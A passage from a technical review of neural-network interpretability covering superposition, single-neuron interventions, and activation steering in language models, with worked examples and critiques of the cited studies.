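For three features in two dimensions, this limit is 0.5, so the 120-degree arrangement is the best possible. As F grows, the limit approaches 1/√n. The root-mean-square overlap over all pairs has the same lower limit.

With an overlap of 1/64, projecting out one feature's direction lowers the reading of another feature, active alone, by only 1/4,096, compared with a quarter in the example above. Deleting a single coordinate also has this small effect on other features, but it lowers the target's reading by the same small fraction. If features are spread evenly over the coordinates, a researcher would have to delete about half the coordinates to halve one feature, and that would halve all the others too.

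Steering has larger side effects because the researcher chooses the strength. If a feature normally has the value 1 and the researcher adds its direction with strength 10, a typical other feature's reading changes by 10/64, or about 0.16. Among 100,000 features with random directions, about 270 would overlap with the target by more than three times the typical amount, and their readings would change by at least 0.47. Half of those changes would be increases, many of which could be large enough to pass a threshold that normally filters out interference.

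Interference also grows with the number of active features, even before any edit. If 100 features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with another feature have random signs, they change its reading by about √100/64, or 0.16. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the change would be ten times larger. In that worst case, k active features in n dimensions change the reading by k/√n, so keeping the change below a tolerance ε would take at least (k/ε)² dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved, in a result that Shi and colleagues review, that a single linear readout needs a width nearly proportional to k² if it has to work for every combination of k features. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of each vector can work with a width roughly proportional to k.

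The worst case rarely happens by chance, but it can be constructed deliberately. Stevinson and colleagues, also in the survey, looked for small changes to the input that would make a simple classifier choose the wrong class. The changes that worked followed the overlaps between the classes' directions. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, its directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. A researcher who adds several steering vectors at once could create a similar worst case by accident.

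Assuming random directions is optimistic for related features. According to Shi and colleagues, toy models trained on correlated features often place them close together, because the features can then help to reconstruct each other. An edit is therefore likely to disturb features related to its target far more than an overlap of 0.016 suggests.

The features discussed so far are ones the model has already computed and stores in the stream. MLP neurons also have to compute new features, and Gurnee and colleagues consider superposition there more complex and less well understood, because the interference passes through nonlinearities. The survey describes an example from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the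 fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it handled all of them about equally well. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

Ablating one neuron in that network would weaken about a dozen features by roughly a sixth each, if the neurons contribute equally. To change one feature, a researcher has to edit its whole set of neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did so by copying one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another. The network's strongest output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

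Language models may use similarly small sets of neurons. In the early layers of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases. For one compound word, the summed activations of three neurons were almost enough to distinguish it from every other combination of tokens they tested. This may be one reason small sets of MLP neurons can form compact circuits.

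### Features that are not single directions

So far, we have treated every feature as a direction, with a single number for its strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish a weak version of this idea, that models represent some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they represent every concept this way. Researchers have reported counterexamples to the strong version.

The best-known multidimensional features are circles. According to the survey, Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle within a two-dimensional plane, and do the same with the months. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they patched only that plane and reproduced most of the effect of patching the whole layer, which suggests that the plane holds most of what the models need to answer questions about days and months.

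Edits can go wrong when the days of the week lie on a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced and Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is 51 degrees further round. Adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's gives a point halfway between the two days in angle, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Projecting out Monday's direction moves Monday to the centre, where there is no day, and moves Tuesday from (0.62, 0.78) to (0, 0.78), which points closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. An edit has to follow the curve to turn Monday cleanly into Tuesday.

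But the circle may not be a single two-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, into a small space. The evidence also differs between models. GPT-2 small has clear circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Nobody tested whether its circles affect the answers.

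Curved features cause trouble for SAEs too, because an SAE describes everything in terms of single directions. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and, according to Shi and colleagues, found that the SAEs needed far more directions to describe a curve than the number of dimensions it occupies. Many SAE features responded to only one part of the curve. On the curve for years, some responded to particular decades and others to particular final digits. Editing one such feature would affect only part of what the curve represents.

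Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, raise a different doubt, which applies even when a feature has a direction. In a network with ReLUs, each neuron is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so an edit along a given direction has an effect proportional to its size. A larger edit can switch neurons on or off, which changes the linear map and therefore the edit's effect. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network classified it as a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of strengths, which the idea of features as directions doesn't specify. They still think that directions are a substantial part of the explanation, and note that the wrong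 class is often related to the right one, as it was here.

### Does superposition explain polysemantic neurons in real models?

If neurons are polysemantic only because the model's feature directions are rotated relative to them, finding the right directions would make clean edits possible. If the cause is superposition, every choice of directions leaves some overlap between features.

Gurnee and colleagues make two claims in arguing for superposition. The first is that models represent more features than they have neurons. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 5 million MLP neurons and probably represents more people than that, not counting any other features. The second is that models tend to align features with neurons, so a rotation can't be the whole explanation. To test this, they compared how well single neurons and random combinations of neurons detected compound words. The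 best single neurons did better than the best random combinations, whereas the two should do equally well in a layer whose features were rotated at random.

The second claim has direct evidence, but the first rests on a plausibility argument. Shi and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show that there are more features than neurons. What looks like one compound word spread over three neurons could also be a combination of finer features, each with its own neuron.

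The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are weaker evidence of what it represents than they seem. Bolukbasi and colleagues, whom the survey cites, showed people the sentences that most strongly activated individual coordinates of the language model BERT. People found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate seemed to have three incompatible meanings, depending on which collection of texts the sentences came from. So finding that a neuron responds to unrelated topics doesn't prove that it carries several features.

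The way models improve with size offers indirect support. If features have roughly random directions in a model of width n, their squared overlaps average 1/n, and Liu and colleagues argued that the model's loss should also be proportional to 1/n. Shi and colleagues report an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 from a fit to publicly available language models, where the theory predicts 1. But Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined only the matrix that produces the output scores, so the result is only weak evidence about the layers in between.

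The survey concludes that no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from each of superposition, rotation and accidents of training. Counting the features in a large SAE can't settle this, because researchers choose the SAE's size in advance and many of its features may describe the same thing. One SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has 34 million features, of which about 12 million are ever active.

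## What can a change to one neuron control?

Researchers have repeatedly found single neurons that, when changed, alter a network's behaviour in one specific way. This is surprising if most neurons carry parts of several features, because changing one should then either do little or disturb several things at once.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early case comes from a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads text step by step and carries a summary forward. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained one to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). One of the 4,096 units in its summary tracked whether the review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units. When the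 researchers fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network was writing, it produced positive or negative reviews respectively, though the negative ones sometimes contained a positive sentence.

Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit holds almost all the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) disputed this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. When they removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, its accuracy on one set of film reviews went from 91.76% to 91.87%. The unit on its own reached 88.52%, and most random sets of 100 units did better. These results show that other units also carry information about sentiment, even though changing this one is enough to control the tone of the text. They don't show what text the network would generate without the unit, because the classifier is separate from the network.

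### Deleting selective units

A unit that responds to only one class of input looks important, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that this is a poor guide to what happens when it is gone. They studied image classifiers and scored each unit's selectivity as

(average for its favourite class − average for all others) / (sum of these two averages)

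A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.5. After scoring units this way, researchers fixed them at zero, one at a time, and measured the loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the resulting increase in loss was only 0.095. In a larger network for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

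Part of the explanation is that a measure of overall performance can hide opposite effects. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some units matter for accuracy on particular classes but little for overall accuracy. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), deleting a selective unit made the network worse at the unit's own category and better at the others. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) also points out that deletion can't show whether a network had to learn selective units, because deletion tests only the trained network.

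### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons have a strong effect without favouring any particular word. Before a language model computes its logits, it normalises the final stream vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last MLP block, which write along directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing along them makes the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks its components in all other directions.

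Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 4 and 2, so the odds between them are about 7.4 to 1. If entropy neurons double the standard deviation, the logits become 2 and 1 and the odds fall to 2.7 to 1. The same token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its divisor fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. Direct logit attribution, a standard method that multiplies a neuron's contribution by the output matrix, treats the divisor as constant and so misses these neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained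 GPT-2 models to work without this normalisation and found that the entropy neurons no longer had a role.

Later work supports the causal effect but limits what it explains. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), fixing 30 entropy neurons at their average values consistently made models more confident on a question-answering task, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so these neurons can't explain why the models' confidence differs before and after it.

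### Dose, trigger and collapse

All these results concern particular neurons. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026), a preprint from the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposes a general rule for when changing one MLP neuron can change behaviour without ruining the text.

The intervention steers along v, the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, by replacing the stream vector r with r + tv, where t is the dose. Later components normalise the stream before reading it, which discards its length and keeps its direction. What matters is therefore how far the dose turns the stream towards v. Liu measures the dose relative to a budget B:

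B = |r| / |v|, g = t / B

At t = B, the added vector is as long as the stream itself. Before the intervention, r and v are usually almost at right angles, so r, tv and their sum form a right triangle. The alignment of the new stream with v, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, is

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

For example, if |r| is 50 and |v| is 0.5, then B is 100. A dose of 31 gives an alignment of 0.30, a dose of 100 gives 0.71, and a dose of 300 gives 0.95. Liu's measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This mainly confirms that the vectors start at right angles, since the rest of the formula follows from geometry.

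As the dose rises, the behaviour changes at an alignment Liu calls the trigger. At another alignment, the ceiling, the output collapses into repetition or scrambled text. One neuron can control the behaviour only if the trigger is below the ceiling, and the range between them is the control window. Liu concedes that this condition is close to a definition. The substantive claim is that researchers can estimate the ceiling before they intervene.

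To find out where collapse occurs, Liu raised the dose on 24 random neurons in each of the six models. The average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.65 times B in five Qwen and Llama models, but only 0.31 times B in Gemma-3-4B. Putting these coefficients into the formula gives the ceilings:

- With a coefficient of 1.4, the ceiling is 1.4 / √(1 + 1.96), or 0.81.
- With Gemma's 0.31, it is 0.31 / √(1 + 0.096), or 0.30.

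### Two switches that work

Changing one neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switches the model's output from English to Chinese. When Liu asked "What is a computer?" and applied the dose to this neuron, the model answered in Chinese. The same happened on all 12 test prompts, and also when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. The trigger was 0.32 and the ceiling was 0.84, so with B at 100, any dose between about 34 and 155 would work.

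Changing one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply instead of add, so that "3 + 4 =" leads to "3 × 4 = 12". The switch happened at a dose between 0.3 and 0.4. For both behaviours, Liu gave comparable doses to ten random neurons in the same layer, and none of them caused the switch, so the model kept adding correctly or writing fluent English.

The two switches differ in timing. The language changed at the first token, while the product never appeared before the eighth token at any dose. When Liu stopped the intervention partway through, the model mostly went back to adding but continued in Chinese because of the text it had already written. Given a Chinese opening and no intervention, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

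In Gemma, a simple switch with a trigger of about 0.3 would have no usable window, because the dose it would need (about 31 with B at 100) is also where the output collapses. Liu attributes this fragility to a stream vector whose length lies almost entirely in one dimension. Suppose a vector of length 100 has 95% of its squared length in one dimension. A dose of g = 0.31 adds a vector of length 31, which is longer than everything outside that dimension combined (about 22). The explanation is provisional, because Phi-3.5-mini also has a fairly concentrated stream but tolerates doses well. Across eight models, the correlation between concentration and fragility wasn't statistically significant.

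Gemma also normalises the MLP block's output before adding it to the stream. The alignment never exceeded 0.19, however far Liu raised a neuron's own activation. A higher alignment required adding v directly to the stream, which the neuron itself could not do.

The conclusion that no range works for simple switches in Gemma is an extrapolation, since the only Gemma neurons that Liu tested for control were related to safety. The alignment needed to trigger a switch also depends on how many tokens the model generates. In Qwen3-4B, the switch to Chinese appeared in the first token at an alignment of 0.28, but after 96 tokens it also appeared at 0.20. If Gemma has a similar neuron, adding its direction to the stream might work in a narrow range below 0.30, though raising its activation still wouldn't.

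### Why a gradient can rank the right neuron last

Researchers often rank neurons by gradient (the slope of the output measure) to avoid testing every one at several doses. Liu argues that this ranking can put the neurons that control a behaviour at the bottom.

The main reason is that a gradient describes only very small changes. Let M be the score of the new behaviour minus that of the old one, and let c be the alignment. Near c = 0,

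M(c) ≈ M(0) + αc + ½βc²

where α is the slope and β the curvature. Take an invented neuron with M(0) = −1, α = 0 and β = 22. Its gradient is zero, but M reaches zero at c = 0.30, where the behaviour switches. Another neuron with α = 1 and β = 0 would need c = 1, far beyond the point of collapse, yet a gradient ranks it first. Real neurons can behave like the first one if they write in a direction that has no immediate effect on the answer but that later layers amplify.

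Liu also argues that gradients favour neurons with long outgoing vectors, which have small budgets and collapse at low doses. But according to the account, this should matter only when every neuron gets the same dose, because a small budget lowers both the dose needed for the switch and the dose that causes collapse by the same factor.

The alternative is a contrastive screen, which runs the model on contrasting sets of prompts, picks the neurons whose activations differ most, and tests them at suitable doses. Liu compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-3B, where four controllers were already known. The screen selected 19 neurons, including all four controllers. The gradient's top 20 included none of them, and 15 of those 20 were inert. The comparison covers only one model and probably favours the screen, because Liu generally finds controllers by using contrasting prompts. It also tests only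 the local gradient for the next token, not methods that average gradients over larger changes.

Other work shows that attribution can find neurons that substantially affect a model's output. Arora and colleagues varied the strength of the highest-ranked neuron in a group they labelled "say a capital". In more than half of the examples, this could change the model's top answer from the state's capital to the state itself, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post, ranked neurons in Gemma-2-2B by the gradient times the difference in activation between two prompts. Copying one neuron's activation from a prompt about San Francisco into one about Dallas raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4%, though it didn't become the top answer. Gradients seem most useful for finding neurons that directly affect the next word, and least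 useful for finding those that act only over several tokens or when changed by a large amount.

Curvature isn't a reliable substitute. When Liu scanned 200 neurons, those with the highest curvature had no control over arithmetic. The simple formula also overestimated the trigger when fitted to positive and negative doses together. Fitting it only to doses of the sign that controlled the behaviour removed most of the error for some neurons, but the formula still failed for the addition neuron. The formula illustrates how a gradient can miss a controller, but it doesn't predict which neurons are controllers.

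### How well does the rule predict?

Liu hand-picked the controllers used to develop the account, so the important test is the one on 15 other neurons in five models. Before giving any dose, Liu predicted whether each neuron's window would be open or closed, and was right for 11 of the 15. Always guessing "open" would have been right for 10, and a difference of one case is no evidence that the rule can identify which neurons offer control. All 15 neurons were also related to safety, so the test provides little evidence about language or arithmetic.

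Liu puts more weight on the predicted ceilings, which were off by 0.14 on average. But guessing a ceiling of 0.81 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron gives the same average error on Liu's published values. The test therefore supports measuring doses relative to B and expecting a lower ceiling in Gemma, but not finer predictions about individual neurons.

The trigger is harder to predict than the ceiling. Liu tried to infer it from the effects of small doses, but these barely distinguished controllers from random neurons in the same layers, so researchers still have to raise the dose and watch for a switch. If the output collapses before a switch appears, Liu classifies the neuron as having no reachable trigger instead of counting it against the rule, which makes the rule harder to refute.

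### When is one neuron enough?

Changing one neuron has most clearly succeeded in switching a model between things it can already do, such as writing in English or Chinese, or adding or multiplying. The rest of the network carries out the selected task. Training can make such control more common. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes models trained with sparse activations, in which raising one coordinate of a layer's activation vector steers a story towards a concept such as work or energy.

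Not every simple choice has a switch of this kind. Liu tested 1,200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and found none that made the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. A quicker check of 57,344 more, covering four of the model's 32 layers, found many that made an opening brace more likely, but the best of them produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. Liu also found no neuron that reversed the order of a sorted list. A few lists came out in descending order, but only when they began with their largest number, and changes to many unrelated neurons had the same effect. Both searches left most of the network untested, and some behaviours may need a set of neurons, such as the 4 to 32 that *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses for steering.

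A neuron that reliably switches a behaviour on may not be where the model computes that behaviour. The neuron in Qwen3-4B adds a single fixed direction to the stream, and one direction can't contain the vocabulary and grammar needed to answer in Chinese. The intervention is also unnaturally strong, since most of these neurons normally have an alignment near zero and reaching 0.32 means turning the whole stream vector by about 19 degrees. The model's response to this doesn't show that it uses the neuron to choose a language in ordinary text. To show that, a researcher would also have to remove the neuron and check whether the model still answers in Chinese when it should.

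Removing one neuron can be misleading too, because other neurons may do the same job. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking any one of a model's critical neurons had little effect on its performance, but masking the whole set made its language abilities collapse.

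## What can a change to the residual stream control?

A researcher can edit the residual stream along any direction, including ones that no single neuron writes along. But it is hard to find a direction that changes the intended behaviour and little else.

### Building a steering vector

The usual method compares the model's activations on two sets of prompts. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, give the example of steering a model towards a fear of marriage. Their prompts ask for the model's thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. The simplest version of the method then goes as follows:

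1. Run the model on all the prompts and save the stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, often the last position.
2. Average the saved vectors for each set and subtract: v = mean(with instruction) − mean(without instruction).
3. On a new prompt without the instruction, add αv to the stream at that layer, either at every position or only at the last.
4. Try several strengths α, because a small one may do nothing and a large one may ruin the text.

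The statements are of the same kind in both sets, so their content largely cancels out. The subtraction leaves whatever differs consistently between the sets, which can include things the researcher didn't intend. For example, the instruction makes a prompt longer, so the two averages may differ partly because of token positions.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, and their average is (2, 3) with the instruction and (1, 1) without it. The difference v is then (1, 2). Adding v to (1, 1) at strength 1 gives (2, 3), the average with the instruction. Adding it at strength 3 gives (4, 7), which may be far from any activation the model normally produces.

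Researchers can also take the direction from a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

To suppress a concept, one can subtract αv or project the direction out. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses a version of projection that starts from the average activation μ:

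r′ = r − ((r − μ)·d)d

Here d has length 1. In the invented example, d points along v and μ is (1.5, 2), the midpoint of the two averages. The edit moves (2, 3) to that midpoint, which is equally far from both averages. The simpler formula r − (r·d)d would move it to (0.4, −0.2), which is further from both averages. Earlier work found that a single direction mediates refusal in a range of chat models.

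### Choosing a layer and a control

Researchers often steer at a middle layer. In the first layers, the model may not have computed the concept yet, and near the end, few layers remain to turn the change into a coherent answer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, chose the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for their SAEs because they expected to find abstract features there. They chose the residual stream over an MLP block's hidden layer partly because the residual stream is narrower, so an SAE takes less compute to train.

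Srivastav switched the output language of two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and found that the middle layers aren't always the best place to intervene. For each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on activations from 20,000 pairs of translated sentences and picked the component that best separated the two languages. A steering strength of 1 moved the stream by the average distance between the languages along that component.

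In Qwen, which has 24 layers, switching from English to Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23. At layer 17 and strength 3, about 95% of the characters in the output were Chinese, compared with none before steering. Switching from English to Spanish worked in layers 5 to 7 and again in layers 17 to 21, whereas Spanish to English worked best in layers 12 to 17. Llama also switched from English to Chinese in its early layers. A setting that works for one pair of languages, one direction or one model may therefore not work for another.

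The last layer was the most sensitive, and intervening there usually made the output collapse into repetition. But in Qwen, intervening there at a strength of only 0.5 gave 98% Chinese characters with little repetition, so the collapse seems to depend on the strength as well as the layer.

Any large enough push can disrupt a model and might change its output language by accident, so researchers need to compare the steering vector with a random direction of the same length. At layer 18 of Qwen, with a strength of 5, the language direction produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for the random one. On Chinese prompts, the direction towards English cut the Chinese share from 89% to 0.1%, while a random push left it at 86.6%. The difference was less clear-cut in Llama, where random pushes in the late layers also shifted the language somewhat.

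A random direction is still a weak control, because it has almost no overlap with most of the directions the model uses. Comparing against one rules out general disruption but doesn't show that the chosen direction works better than a direction for a related concept, which would be a stricter control.

When Srivastav projected out the language direction in early or middle layers, Qwen kept answering Chinese prompts in Chinese. At the last layer, the same change cut the Chinese share from 89% to 17.6%, and the output turned mostly to English. Srivastav infers that English is the model's default. The result in early and middle layers doesn't prove that the direction is unused there, because later layers can still recover the language from the prompt.

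Srivastav also claims that steering preserves meaning, but the measurements cover only language, repetition and variety. In one published example, steering towards Spanish changed the language as intended but also changed the answer. Given a sentence about a diabetes researcher, the unsteered model began by identifying who had made the statement. The steered model began by writing that it hoped the information would be useful, misspelling the first word, and then asked what the question was about.

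### Turning up one feature of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE supplies millions of directions without anyone having to write contrasting prompts. Its user looks for a feature whose strongest examples have something in common, then sets ("clamps") that feature to a chosen value. If the feature's natural value is f and the researcher clamps it to c, the edit is

r′ = r + (c − f)w

where w is the feature's direction and the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct stays as it was. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the size of the push depends on how active the feature already is.

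When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to 10 times its highest natural value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

Another feature responds to many kinds of error in code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. With the feature set to 3 times its maximum, the model produced an error message for a correct program. At −5 times, it gave the result a buggy program would have produced without its bug. At this setting, adding another prompt marker to the end of the text made the model rewrite the code without the bug, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

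The clearest example uses a feature that responds to functions that add numbers. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for its output on 1 and 2. The model normally answered 2. When they clamped the addition feature to 5 times its maximum, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

These edits show that a direction can affect a particular step of the task as well as the topic of the text. But they are single examples, so they don't show how often such edits work, and they set the features to values far above their natural range. The directions also don't just reproduce individual neurons. For 82% of sampled features from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

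### How often does steering work?

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ran a test on 512 concepts, which gives a better idea of reliability. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, they extracted directions for fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and love of particular places. They used a Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that learns which directions in its input best predict a label. In one example, described in MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, they extracted a direction from 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. When they strengthened that direction in a model that handles images and asked about the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth, the model answered like a conspiracy theorist.

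UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took less than a minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 training examples. Steering also improved performance on some tasks, such as translating programs from Python to C++. The researchers observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer, but they couldn't test closed models such as Claude because steering requires access to the activations.

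Success depends heavily on which token the vector is taken from. Every prompt in the chat format of Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Beaglehole and colleagues always took their vectors from the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four positions, keeping the data and the learning algorithm the same. The table shows the share of concepts they could steer towards.

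| Position that supplied the vector | Fears | Moods | Average of all five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

Anyone who tested only the closing marker would have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears. A failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

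The last row uses attention to choose the position. At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token that attended most to the instruction, assuming that it held most of the information about the concept. Using the best fixed position for each class would have given an average of 73.5%, so most of the gain comes from not using the same position for every class. They then trained the algorithm to predict how strongly each prompt's token attended to the instruction, rather than only whether the instruction was present, and steered only the layers where that attention was significantly high. The complete method succeeded on about 95% of the concepts.

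The aim and the context matter too. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares five steering methods on 17 datasets and three models, and reports that success depends on the combination of method, model and aim. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) describes attempts to transfer a programming strategy by copying the internal state from a program in one language into a run where the model writes in another. Success depended on both languages. When the transfer worked, the model sometimes wrote the strategy in a form it wouldn't have used if asked in words, apparently because the copied state also carried coding patterns from the first language. This happened more often when the languages were very different, such as an imperative and a functional one.

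### What does it cost?

Steering can change a behaviour but make the answer less coherent. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested Goodfire's automatic feature-steering tool on 10 goals with 30 prompts each, in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model graded the answers for the intended behaviour and for coherence. Steering alone lowered the coherence score by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the behaviour than the goal required. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt gave strong results without the loss of coherence.

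The post tests only one tool, and its scores don't measure whether steering makes the model worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, list other reported side effects, including less fluent text, less varied answers and unstable changes in untargeted behaviour. They suspect that many of these problems arise because steering moves activations in straight lines.

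### Following a curve instead of a line

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. A route along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested both routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations from prompts with the same answer, which gave one point for each day. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they fitted a smooth curve through the seven points.

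For linear steering, they replaced the model's activation with points along the straight line

r(t) = (1 − t)r₀ + t·r₁

where r₀ and r₁ are the averages for the first and last day and t runs from 0 to 1. For manifold steering, they moved in equal steps along the fitted curve instead. They tried 50 points on each route and averaged the model's output probabilities over 16 prompts.

The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight lines, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single day. The same contrast appeared with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

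To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities without intervention. They then computed the distance from each steered output p to the nearest point q on that curve:

distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the averages over each route.

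| Task | Along the curve | Along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve was about 2.8 times better on average. But the distances for letters and ages were large even along the curve, so following it doesn't guarantee natural outputs.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a path through the model's natural outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the curve they had fitted to the activations. For weekdays, the activations it found matched that curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. This makes it less likely that the curve is just a convenient way to draw the data.

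Moving along a curved route can also change one property without changing another. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model a long sequence of words produced by a random walk on a 5 by 5 grid, with one word for each square. The model's activations came to reflect the grid. Moving along one axis of a surface fitted to the activations changed the row but not the column, and moving along the other axis changed the column but not the row. Moving in a straight line again produced jumps.

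Following the curve helps mainly with intermediate values and partial changes, and with concepts whose natural activations bend strongly. At t = 1, both methods insert almost the same activation, so someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday gains little from the curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial data, the advantage of a curved method over a linear one grew with both the curvature and the strength of the steering.

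To fit such a curve, a researcher normally has to know the concept's values and collect prompts for each. This is easy for weekdays but much harder for a concept like honesty. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by learning the curved surface from unlabelled activations.

### A direction that is readable but does little

A researcher may be able to read a concept from a direction in the residual stream without being able to use that direction to control the model. Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested this in *Representation Without Control* using the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after losing money on paper, for example on shares they still hold, and less once they have sold and the loss is final.

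The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B pairs of stories that differed in whether the outcome was still open or already settled. From 756 pairs, they computed the difference between the two versions' average activations at layer 18, which gave them a direction. This direction generalised to a separate set of 756 pairs, where the settled version lay further along it in 91% of cases. In the stories that asked for a gambling or investment decision, the figure was 81%.

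They then added the direction at the last token of 648 such prompts, which asked the model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk between 1 and 5. Pushes of +50 and −50 both raised the average wager, by 7 and 12 francs respectively, whereas pushing towards "settled" and towards "open" should have had opposite effects if the direction governed the decision. The median change was zero at every strength, up to +150.

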